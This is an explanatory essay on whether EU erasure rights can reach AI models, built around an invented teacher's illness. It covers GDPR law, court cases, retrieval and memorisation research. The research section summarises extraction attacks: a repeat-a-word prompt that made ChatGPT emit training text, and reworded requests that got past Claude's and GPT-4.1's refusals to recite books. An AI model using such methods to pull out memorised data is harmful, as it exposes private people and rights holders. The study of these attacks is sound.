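# Whether legal erasure duties can shape how AI models store and retrieve knowledge

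## What must be erased, and where does a language model keep what it knows?

Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people the right to erasure, also known as the right to be forgotten. This right lets them require an organisation to delete information about them. The regulation covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, who is called the data subject. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, has the duty to erase it.

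A database operator can meet an erasure duty by finding the row with the person's name and deleting it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, stores what it learned from its training text in billions of numbers, and nobody can identify which ones hold information about a particular person.

### What the law requires

The right is conditional, and a data subject needs one of six grounds:

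- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. (An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.)
- The processing was unlawful.
- Another EU or national law requires deletion.
- The data come from an online service offered to a child.

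For language models, the most important grounds for erasure are objection and unlawful processing. Developers copy much of their training text from the web without asking the people it mentions, so consent is rarely their legal basis. They tend to rely on "legitimate interests", which permits processing without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the developer's. Article 21 lets people object to processing on this basis, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The developer must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling reasons to continue.

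Even a person with a valid ground for erasure cannot obtain it to the extent that the controller needs the data for certain protected purposes. One is freedom of expression and information, which is why newspapers can often keep their archives. The regulation's preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) singles out news archives and press libraries and calls for a broad reading of "journalism". Legal obligations, public tasks, public health and legal claims also count. So do archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, but only where erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The preamble treats privately funded research and "technological development" as scientific research, so an AI company could try to invoke this exception. It would still struggle to show that erasing one person's records would seriously impair its research.

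Article 12(3) gives the controller one month from receiving the request to tell the person what it has done. It can take two further months if the complexity and number of requests make that necessary, provided it explains the delay within the first month. A controller that refuses has one month to give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

Erasing one copy achieves little if others still hold the data, so Article 19 requires the controller to tell every recipient that received the data from it about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The controller must also name those recipients if the person asks. If the controller has made the data public, Article 17(2) requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies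 erased.

Article 16 also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Article 25, on data protection by design, requires controllers to build the regulation's principles into their systems from the planning stage. Article 58(2)(g) allows national data protection authorities to order erasure.

The European Data Protection Board, where those authorities agree common positions, counted more than 500 final decisions on erasure in its register of cross-border cases, more than on any other subject. The figure comes from its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which also covers a 2025 survey of 764 controllers, from ministries and hospitals to online casinos. Most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. More than a dozen authorities came across difficulties with the exceptions, which some controllers applied automatically without looking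 at the individual case.

The GDPR may yet change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the governments kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change, and added safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data to train AI models. The European Parliament had not settled its own position by then.

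### Google Spain

The idea of a right to be forgotten reached the wider public before the GDPR existed, through a dispute over old newspaper notices. In January and March 1998, the Spanish daily *La Vanguardia* printed notices that named Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction to recover social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to those pages, although the proceedings against him had ended long before. He complained to the Spanish data protection authority in March 2010.

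The authority upheld his complaint against Google but rejected the one against the newspaper, which had published the notices on a ministry's order to attract as many bidders as possible. Google challenged the decision in court, and the Spanish judges referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered them in *Google Spain and Google* (2014).

The judges applied the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. They reasoned that searching for a name gives any internet user a structured overview of someone's life that would otherwise be very hard to piece together. That made the search engine's processing separate from the newspaper's, and possibly more intrusive. Google therefore had to remove the links from search results for the man's name, even though the newspaper's pages stayed up and even if publishing them was lawful.

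Two further points in the judgment bear on AI models. A person does not have to show that the link causes harm, and accurate information that a company initially processed lawfully can become excessive or irrelevant with time. In this case, sixteen years had passed. The Court of Justice held that the person's rights generally outweigh both the search company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. The public's interest can outweigh those rights if the person has a role in public life.

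The remedy covered only searches on the name, so a search on other words could still bring up the auction notice. It was technically easy, because a search engine keeps an index that links a name to a list of web addresses, and an engineer can remove one address from that list without changing anything else.

### How a model learns

The discussion from here on uses an invented case. Ines Maurer teaches at a secondary school. Eleven years ago she had lymphoma, and a local newspaper wrote about a charity run her colleagues organised for her. She recovered. Recently a landlord asked a chat assistant about her by name, and the answer mentioned the cancer. She has now asked the company behind the assistant to erase the information about her illness. What erasing it would involve depends on where it was stored.

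It may have come from the model itself. A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights are the adjustable numbers inside that function. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are random too.

Training adjusts them. Developers assemble an enormous collection of text, and software runs passages from it through the model, comparing each prediction with the word that actually follows. Suppose a passage reads "Ines Maurer is recovering from lymphoma", and the model gives the last word a probability *p* of 0.001. The size of the error, called the loss, is −ln *p*, or about 6.9. Had the model given the word a probability of 0.5, the loss would have been about 0.7. For each weight *w* the software works out how the loss *L* would respond to a tiny change in that weight, and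 then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step of this procedure, called gradient descent, changes a great many weights very slightly. The next batch of text, on unrelated subjects, changes the same weights again, and this repeats an enormous number of times. By the end, the effect of the newspaper's sentence is spread thinly across all the weights, along with the effects of all the other text. No weight stands for Ines, and any weight that helps to produce her name also helps to produce a vast amount of unrelated text.

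The CNIL, the French data protection authority, says in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that the contribution of each piece of data is "diffuse" and that researchers are still working on methods to trace it. Only some kinds of model have this problem. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, can keep some of their training examples as explicit parts of the model, and the CNIL points out that a controller can then act on a person's data directly.

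A model can reproduce a text even from a diffuse trace. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of rectification and erasure in machine learning, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) note that models can leak training data word for word or nearly so, which is called memorisation. They also warn against treating a model as a copy of its training data. A model may retain nothing usable from a passage, because its capacity is limited and training involves chance. It may also produce statements that no training text contained, either by inferring them from other material or by fabricating them, which is known as hallucination. Finding the article about the charity run in the training data would therefore not establish that the model can recite it.

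### How a model looks things up

The information in the landlord's answer may have come from an external store rather than the model's weights. Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch text from such a store while preparing an answer.

A store might hold three documents: the school's staff page, the newspaper article about the run and a bus timetable. Software first converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its subject matter and saves that list beside the text. These lists form the index. When the landlord later types "Who is Ines Maurer?", the software converts the question in the same way, compares the result with the index and picks the closest match, here the newspaper article. It then puts the article, the question and an instruction to answer from the supplied document into the prompt, the text that goes into the model. The model generates its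 answer by continuing the prompt.

The weights stay the same throughout, and the answer can mention lymphoma even if they contain nothing about Ines. Engineers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An assistant that searches the live web works the same way, but uses a search engine instead of the private store.

### One request in five places

Ines's illness can thus sit in several places at once, and her request means something different in each.

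**Conversation logs** are the records a provider keeps of what users typed and what the assistant answered. If Ines once asked the assistant about follow-up scans, the provider can delete that exchange like any other record under her account. Closing the account may not be enough. The EDPB describes controllers who let people delete an account or an app but kept the underlying data in their internal systems, thinking they had complied with a request for erasure. The landlord's conversation is harder to deal with because it sits under the landlord's account, and a text search for her name will also turn up every other Ines Maurer. Timing also matters because some providers reuse conversations for further training, as Grasshoff and colleagues observe, and information about her illness can then pass from the log into the next model.

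**A retrieval store** is the easiest place to delete information. After someone deletes the newspaper article and its index entry, the next question about Ines brings up only the staff page. The CNIL therefore treats connected knowledge bases as a case where people can exercise their rights in practice. Ines must still find the right controller, which is the assistant's supplier if it built the store, or a letting agency if the agency connected its own files to the assistant. The CNIL warns that people can easily blame the model for content that came from another part of the system.

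If the article came from a live web search, her position resembles that of Costeja González. The newspaper can probably keep its page, and she would ask the assistant's operator to stop fetching it in response to her name.

Even after these deletions, personal data can remain in back-ups, a concern raised by half of the authorities that responded to the EDPB's survey. Some controllers waited until a newer back-up overwrote the old one, while others replaced the person's data with strings of random characters. Deletion from ordinary systems is still simpler than the cases discussed next.

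**The training dataset** is legally much like any other large collection of data, and Ines has a good case there. Health information is among the sensitive categories that get special protection under Article 9 of the GDPR. The CNIL's example of a valid erasure request comes from a person who points out that a dataset contains sensitive data about them which no exemption justifies. Finding the article about her is hard, because it is among a huge number of web pages that nobody has sorted by person. A developer does not have to keep identifying details just to make such searches possible, but Ines can help by supplying the article's web address. The CNIL suggests that developers index the addresses they have copied from, so that they can look one up.

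Once the developer has found the article and removed it, it must also notify anyone who received the dataset. The CNIL recommends licence terms that oblige re-users to carry out erasures too. These steps change the data the next model will learn from but not the model already in service, so the CNIL wants developers to tell people whether they have acted on the dataset, the model or both. Otherwise, a developer could truthfully say "we have deleted your data" after changing only the dataset, while the model still gave the landlord the same answer.

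**Outputs** don't exist until somebody asks for them, so there are no ready-made answers about Ines to erase. Past answers survive in the logs and wherever users have saved them. A provider can try to prevent future ones with a filter that detects her name together with her illness. If the assistant wrongly states that she is still ill, she can invoke the right to rectification, and the CNIL recognises damaging inaccuracies as a reason to object. She cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from a retrieved page, the weights or a wrong guess.

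**The weights** are the hard case, and the first problem is finding out whether they hold anything about Ines. The CNIL recommends that developers query the model with carefully chosen prompts, and it allows them to ask the person for prompts likely to bring the information out. Ines could supply the opening lines of the newspaper article to see whether the model completes them. Retrieval has to be switched off for this test, since otherwise the assistant may fetch the page. Even then, the result is weak evidence, because a correct completion may be a guess from context and a failed one shows only that this particular prompt did not work. The CNIL concludes that controllers currently cannot, in general, identify everything a model has memorised about a person unless that person supplies further information.

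Even if the test succeeds and the model reproduces the article, the developer has no entry to delete. It can retrain the model on a dataset without the article, which removes the information but is very expensive, or it can leave the weights unchanged and filter the output. How much of this the law can require for one teacher's medical history depends on what is proportionate, and regulators have begun to take positions on that question.

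Copies add to the difficulty. When a developer publishes its weights for download, other companies adapt them and pass on the results, which may retain whatever the original model memorised about Ines. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", because companies in the chain typically know nothing about participants more than one step away. The duties in Articles 17(2) and 19 to inform others depend on the developer being able to find out who they are. Ines's whole claim against the weights, including the original ones, depends on their containing personal data in the legal sense, and the authorities have disagreed about whether they do.

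## Do a model's weights contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for as long as it keeps the model, and Ines's request applies to the weights. Otherwise, the developer can store, copy and sell the trained model without data protection law applying to the file.

### The Hamburg thesis

The best-known argument that a model's weights do not contain personal data comes from HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg. It gives the example of the name "Mia Müller", which a tokenizer splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", fragments that also appear in many other words. Training then relates the tokens to one another through lists of numbers called embeddings. These capture, for instance, that in some contexts "ller" follows "Mü" more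 often than "he", which would form the German word *Mühe* (effort). The authority regarded this as a fact about language, not about anyone called Mia Müller.

Personal data must "relate" to a person, so the authority reviewed what the Court of Justice had already accepted as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the coded strings that advertising companies use to record people's privacy choices. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. The authority argued that tokens and embeddings don't point to anyone, so the weights hold no information about a person, and it doesn't matter how easily someone could identify one.

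The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it argued that a matching output could be a coincidence. It also argued that attacks take expertise, time and access to the training data for checking the results, and that some might break German criminal law. These limits matter because the Court of Justice counts only lawful means of identification that do not require disproportionate effort.

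It followed that storing a model is not "processing" under the GDPR, that nobody can demand erasure from the model itself, and that a company may use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. People keep their rights over the chatbot's inputs and outputs, and the training must still comply with the law.

According to the HmbBfDI, Denmark's authority had taken the same view in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data even though the analysts needed personal data to write it. The German industry association Bitkom argues in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) that models do not store personal data in the way that databases do.

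The comparison with statistics holds for most of what a model learns, but not for memorised text. Nobody can learn that Ines had cancer from the average age of 10,000 patients in a study, whereas they can learn it from a model that completes the sentence about her lymphoma. The argument about tokens would also imply that an ordinary text file of the article contains no personal data, because the file consists of numbers that stand for letters, and none of those numbers relates to Ines either. Whether a file or a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can recover the sentence from it.

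The Hamburg authority addressed a version of this objection. It rejected the comparison with encryption because no key can restore the complete training data from a model. That is true, but recovering a single passage is enough to cause Ines's problem. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) argued that the prompt is the key, and that how likely people are to use it depends on the application. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, took a stricter view. Her *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) points out that chatbot users can extract training data with prompts as simple as "Who is…".

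The authority has since given up its thesis. According to Pesch's *AI hot mess*, two people who were in the courtroom reported that it dropped the view on 22 May 2025, at a hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts. Five days later, HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) told users that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. This statement about technology does not strictly contradict the legal thesis, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores nothing about anyone. The authority's annual report, HmbBfDI's *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), confirms that an EDPB opinion has replaced the Hamburg theses.

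### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB for that opinion in September 2024, noting that the national authorities had no common position. The board answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

A model built to give out personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice so that it can mimic them, cannot be anonymous. The EDPB rejected a blanket answer for all other models trained on personal data. It reasoned that information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that representing this information as mathematical objects does not stop it from being personal data. Authorities must therefore assess each model separately.

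A model is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
- the likelihood that such data come out in response to queries, whether or not the user was looking for them.

The EDPB added that the likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject". A model that readily outputs one private person's phone number would fail this test, even if it protects almost everyone else's information.

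The assessment has to cover all the means that are, in the words of the GDPR's preamble, "reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. Relevant factors include how distinctive the training records are, who has access to the model, what other information those people have, how much time and money they would need, and how the technology is developing. For Ines, the people to consider include a landlord who types her name into a chat window, a former colleague who remembers how the article began, and a researcher who has downloaded the weights and can run millions of queries. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use, but it must still consider outsiders who might obtain the model by accident or through a leak.

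The developer must supply the evidence. Authorities should look at how it chose and filtered its sources, whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, and how well the finished model resisted attacks. Output filters can make leaks through queries less likely, but they may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the kind of attack it covered. The records should include who ran the tests, how they ran them, what they found, and the ratio of training data to parameters.

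If the authority finds this documentation unconvincing, it can conclude that the developer breached its duty of accountability, without evidence that the model has leaked personal data. If the documentation convinces the authority, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, even if the training was unlawful, as long as that operation involves no personal data.

The CNIL's July 2025 guidance on the status of models says that a developer that trained on personal data should normally attack its own model to test for leaks and document the results, unless a leak is clearly implausible. The CNIL also accepts that a company can build a model containing personal data into a system so well protected that using the system falls outside the GDPR. The weights could then be personal data for the developer, while a business customer using the system would have no GDPR duties for them.

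Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, doubts that many models would qualify as anonymous. IAPP's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models* quotes its view that complete anonymisation is "generally not reliably possible". The BfDI held a consultation in summer 2025, and two of its officials, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), summarised the 30 responses in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. More than half of the responses came from business. One sixth of respondents thought language models are never anonymous, one sixth thought they always are, and the rest wanted a risk-based assessment. The officials noted that the view that models are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB.

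Pesch accepts that a model could be anonymous even if researchers can extract some personal data from it, provided that identification is not reasonably likely. But she considers it highly probable or even certain that at least some people will be identified from general-purpose models that anyone can use, partly because privacy researchers keep trying to identify people and succeeding.

### Data that only some people can link

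In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case about data from which one organisation can identify people and another cannot. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors (CJEU press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). The SRB collected their comments and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Its privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates privacy in the EU institutions, held that the SRB should have told the people who commented.

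Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) sets out three findings from the judgment, *EDPS v SRB*. Personal opinions necessarily relate to the people who hold them. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data from the recipient's point of view. The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects their data, so the SRB could not rely on Deloitte not knowing who they were. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in identical terms, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains.

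The judgment supports the view that whether a model contains personal data can depend on who holds it. A firm that uses a language model only to sort invoices, and gives staff no way to ask it questions, could argue that it has no reasonable means of learning anything about Ines. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot. Deloitte had codes without the list that linked them to names, but a language model may have learned Ines's name together with her illness, so the landlord could bring up the illness by typing "Ines Maurer".

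The EDPB is now working the judgment into its general rules. It adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Covington's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, information is anonymous if it does not relate to an individual or if nobody can identify the individual it concerns. Opinion 28/2024 tells authorities to apply the EDPB's latest guidance on anonymisation, so the final guidelines will affect how they assess models.

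### What researchers have got out of models

The EDPB's test depends on how likely a leak is, which researchers can measure. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, were the first to do this on a large scale. They had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, generate 600,000 pieces of text, then picked out 1,800 candidates using statistical signs of memorisation, such as unusually high confidence. A check against the training data confirmed that 604 were memorised. Leaving aside news stories, 46 contained people's names, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. Some of the memorised text came from a single document, although it often occurred many times within that document.

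Three years after this result, the Hamburg authority wrote that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data. But the result came from GPT-2, which was trained on web pages without fine-tuning.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, went on to test ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to act as an assistant and not to recite its training text. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions, the model stopped repeating the word and began producing passages from its training text. OpenAI had not published that text, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of web data they had assembled, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. About $200 of queries produced more than 10,000 different memorised passages. Of the outputs they tested for personal information,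 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

The HmbBfDI replied that the $200 covered only the queries, not the researchers' expertise, their working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of web data. This is a fair point about the cost of the study, but someone who wants a phone number can simply dial it and doesn't need that data to prove where it came from. OpenAI also blocked this attack, but that doesn't show that the text was gone from the model.

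### How much can a model hold?

A model can memorise only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added more data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. When trained on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their limit, and then relied more on general patterns.

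The figure allows a rough calculation for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and, as Bortnikov and Gosten note, 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its capacity would be

70 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes.

How much text fits into that depends on how predictable the text is. If a good model would give the correct next token a probability *p* without having memorized it, storing that token takes −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose that *p* is typically 1 in 8, or 3 bits per token. The whole training set would then take 45 trillion bits, and the model has room for about 0.6% of it. This is an upper limit, because the same weights also have to hold grammar and general knowledge. The calculation also assumes that a measurement on small models applies to one almost fifty times larger.

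So the Hamburg authority was right that nobody can reconstruct the full training set from the weights. But 0.6% of 15 trillion tokens is still about 84 billion tokens, the length of some 840,000 novels. On the same assumptions, a 400-word newspaper article takes up roughly 1,600 bits, which fewer than 500 parameters can hold. Limited capacity therefore doesn't rule out storing any particular text, including the one about Ines.

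Repetition largely determines which texts a model stores. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more when a passage appears more often in the training data. Models also recite more when the prompt contains more of the original context.

A model can memorise far more of one book than another. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the individual tokens' probabilities, so a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average to reproduce the passage half the time. Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of the model in the calculation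 above, was at least 50% likely to reproduce passages covering 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book, compared with 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous fantasy novel. The researchers found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books they tested.

Those tests relied on access to the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) instead tested four commercial models through their providers' normal services. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without any trickery and produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many altered versions of the request until one worked. Claude then produced up to 95.8% of a book, while GPT-4.1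 stopped after about 4%. Developers have since replaced all four models, and results for one model are weak evidence about the next. But the results do show that a model's weights can contain almost an entire book even when the chatbot seems harmless in everyday use.

### What this means for one person

A model is less likely to memorise text about someone like Ines than the text of *Harry Potter*, but for data protection law, facts matter more than wording. A model that has never memorised a sentence of the article may still have learned that Ines had lymphoma. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tests for facts of this kind by comparing the probability a model gives to a true statement about a person with the probability it gives to false alternatives, using several phrasings. For Ines, the test would check whether the model gives "lymphoma" a higher probability than "asthma" or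 "diabetes" after her name. Across 200 people and 15 models, the associations were stronger for people with a larger presence on the web, and in larger models.

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) later found that GPT-4o could state 11 features of everyday users, including gender, hair colour and languages, with an accuracy of 60% or more. Much of this could be guesswork. A model could infer from the name alone that someone called Ines is a woman, without having been trained on any data about her. The EDPB's opinion covers personal data that a model infers statistically, even incorrectly, but its anonymity test concerns people whose data the developer trained on. If the training data included nothing about Ines, it is hard to say that the weights contain *her* data.

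These measurements make it difficult to call a large model trained on the open web anonymous. The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every data subject, including the politicians and celebrities such models readily answer questions about. Some respondents to the German consultation objected that extraction mainly affects public figures, who have different expectations of privacy. Those expectations may help a developer justify the processing, but they do not make the data anonymous.

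Even if Ines establishes that the model contains personal data, however, she also needs it to contain data about her. A model can contain personal data about a head of government but none about Ines, in which case the developer has nothing of hers to erase. She appears online only on a staff page and in one local newspaper article, so the model may well have stored nothing usable about her. It is more likely to have stored something if dozens of websites copied the article.

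### Copyright courts face the same question

Judges in copyright cases have had to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work, and in November 2025 two courts came to opposite conclusions within a week.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. The court still had to decide whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by distributing the model there. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November, the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. It ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one, because the model did not store Getty's pictures and never had. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty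 to take this point to the Court of Appeal.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the dataset as a whole. The Munich Regional Court rejected this argument in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November. It found the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by coincidence, and held that memorising them in the weights was itself an act of copying, even though the model held them only as probabilities. OpenAI could still appeal.

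The courts had different evidence as well as different laws. The Munich judges had outputs that matched the lyrics. In London, Getty argued that it did not need to show that the finished model held copies, because Stability had made copies during training, and the court rejected that argument. The London judgment therefore does not establish that weights can never contain a copy. The Munich judgment covers only nine songs that the model could recite, not everything in the training data.

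Neither ruling binds a data protection authority, but the Munich court rejected two arguments that Hamburg had relied on, coincidence and the abstract form of the weights. Copyright is also too narrow a test for Ines, because it protects the newspaper's wording, while the GDPR protects information about her however it is worded.

### California writes the answer into law

California's legislature settled the general question by statute. Assembly Bill 1008, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. This avoids the debate about tokens and embeddings, because the test for an AI system is what it can output.

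The change is of limited use to people in Ines's position. The Act does not treat information as personal if a business reasonably believes that widely distributed media lawfully made it public, and a newspaper article about a charity run could well fall under that exclusion. The right to deletion also covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and Ines never gave the developer anything. Even if she established in California that an AI system can contain personal information, she might have no right to make the developer delete the article's contents from it.

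## What have regulators ordered, and what came of it?

European authorities have suspended a chatbot, fined its developer and gone to court to keep people's posts out of training data. As far as the public record shows, none has ordered a company to retrain or delete a leading language model. They have the power to do so, since the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lists erasing a model among the measures they can impose when proportionate. The best-known orders to destroy models came from the United States and concerned much smaller systems.

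### Italy suspends ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, began an investigation that soon went well beyond the bug. According to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante suspected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data and had no legal basis for training on that data. It also objected that ChatGPT made false statements about people and that nothing stopped young children from using it.

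On 30 March, the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Twelve days later, the authority agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. Four of them concerned objection or erasure:

- an online tool that let people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of data that OpenAI had obtained about them from third parties, both for training and for running the service
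- a tool for having false statements about oneself corrected or, if the technology did not allow that, having one's data erased
- a separate tool that let ChatGPT's users object to training on the data OpenAI collected from their use of the service, if the company relied on legitimate interests for that training
- a campaign in the Italian media to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data and that they could ask for erasure.

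The condition on false statements makes erasure the fallback for a company that cannot correct them. But correcting or erasing a fact in a language model means changing its weights, so a developer that cannot correct a fact may well be unable to erase it either.

By the end of April, OpenAI had published a form for objections and erasure requests, and ChatGPT was back online in Italy. The company told the Garante that it was still looking for a way to correct mistakes. It later said that it corrects them through further training where possible, and otherwise stops ChatGPT from giving out the person's information. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI said that it honours the right to be forgotten by keeping the data out of ChatGPT's answers and out of the training data for future models. It added that personal data "dematerialise" once software has turned the text into tokens. The Hamburg authority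 published a similar argument later that year.

Under this procedure, Ines could stop ChatGPT from mentioning her lymphoma and keep the newspaper article out of the next model. The current model's weights would stay the same, and none of the nine conditions mentioned them.

Still, the suspension changed the product faster than anything that followed. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, age checks and a way to opt out of training.

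### The fine and its annulment

In January 2024, the Garante formally accused OpenAI of several breaches. The accusation most closely related to the contents of the model's weights was that ChatGPT generated inaccurate personal data, which the GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante penalised OpenAI for failing to report the March 2023 incident to the Garante, failing to show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training, giving poor privacy information, having no age checks and failing to run the media campaign as ordered. The penalised breaches did not include inaccuracy, which was probably one of the continuing breaches that the Garante had sent to the Irish authority.

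The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, in newspapers and online. Neither measure required OpenAI to change a model. The finding on legal basis could in principle have supported an erasure order, because unlawful processing is a ground for erasure. But the Garante criticised OpenAI for being unable to show that it had chosen a legal basis in time. It did not conclude that training could have no legal basis, a finding that would have been a much stronger argument for deleting the model.

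OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante had no power to make it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company established in the EU that processes data across borders answers to a single lead authority, the one in the country of its main or only EU establishment. The lead authority runs the case, and the other authorities take part. A company without any EU establishment has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it.

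OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the bug, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised the subsidiary on 15 February 2024. The Garante began its sanctions procedure three weeks before that recognition but issued the fine more than eight months after it.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains a lead authority mid-case, so both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which pending cases move to the new lead authority. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing breaches, and that it could still punish breaches OpenAI had completed before February 2024. It cited the opinion's statement that the question "mainly" concerns continuing breaches.

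The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The test is whether an authority has already taken its final decision, because that sets a clear date after which the case can no longer move to another authority. The Garante's distinction would also have forced judges to examine the nature of each breach before they knew whether the authority was entitled to investigate it, and could have split one case between several authorities.

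The Garante also argued that the rules in force at the time of the breaches should apply. The court answered that only the facts had changed, not the rules. It accepted that a national authority can sometimes act without the lead authority, for instance if a case affects people in only one country or calls for urgent interim measures, but found that no such exception applied.

The judge did not examine the other nine grounds, so the judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) predicts that the alleged breaches will pass to the DPC. It also describes choosing a country and quickly getting an establishment recognised there as a strategic way for companies to manage risk. The one-stop-shop rule is meant to produce consistent decisions, but here it let OpenAI move a pending case to another country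 by opening an office there.

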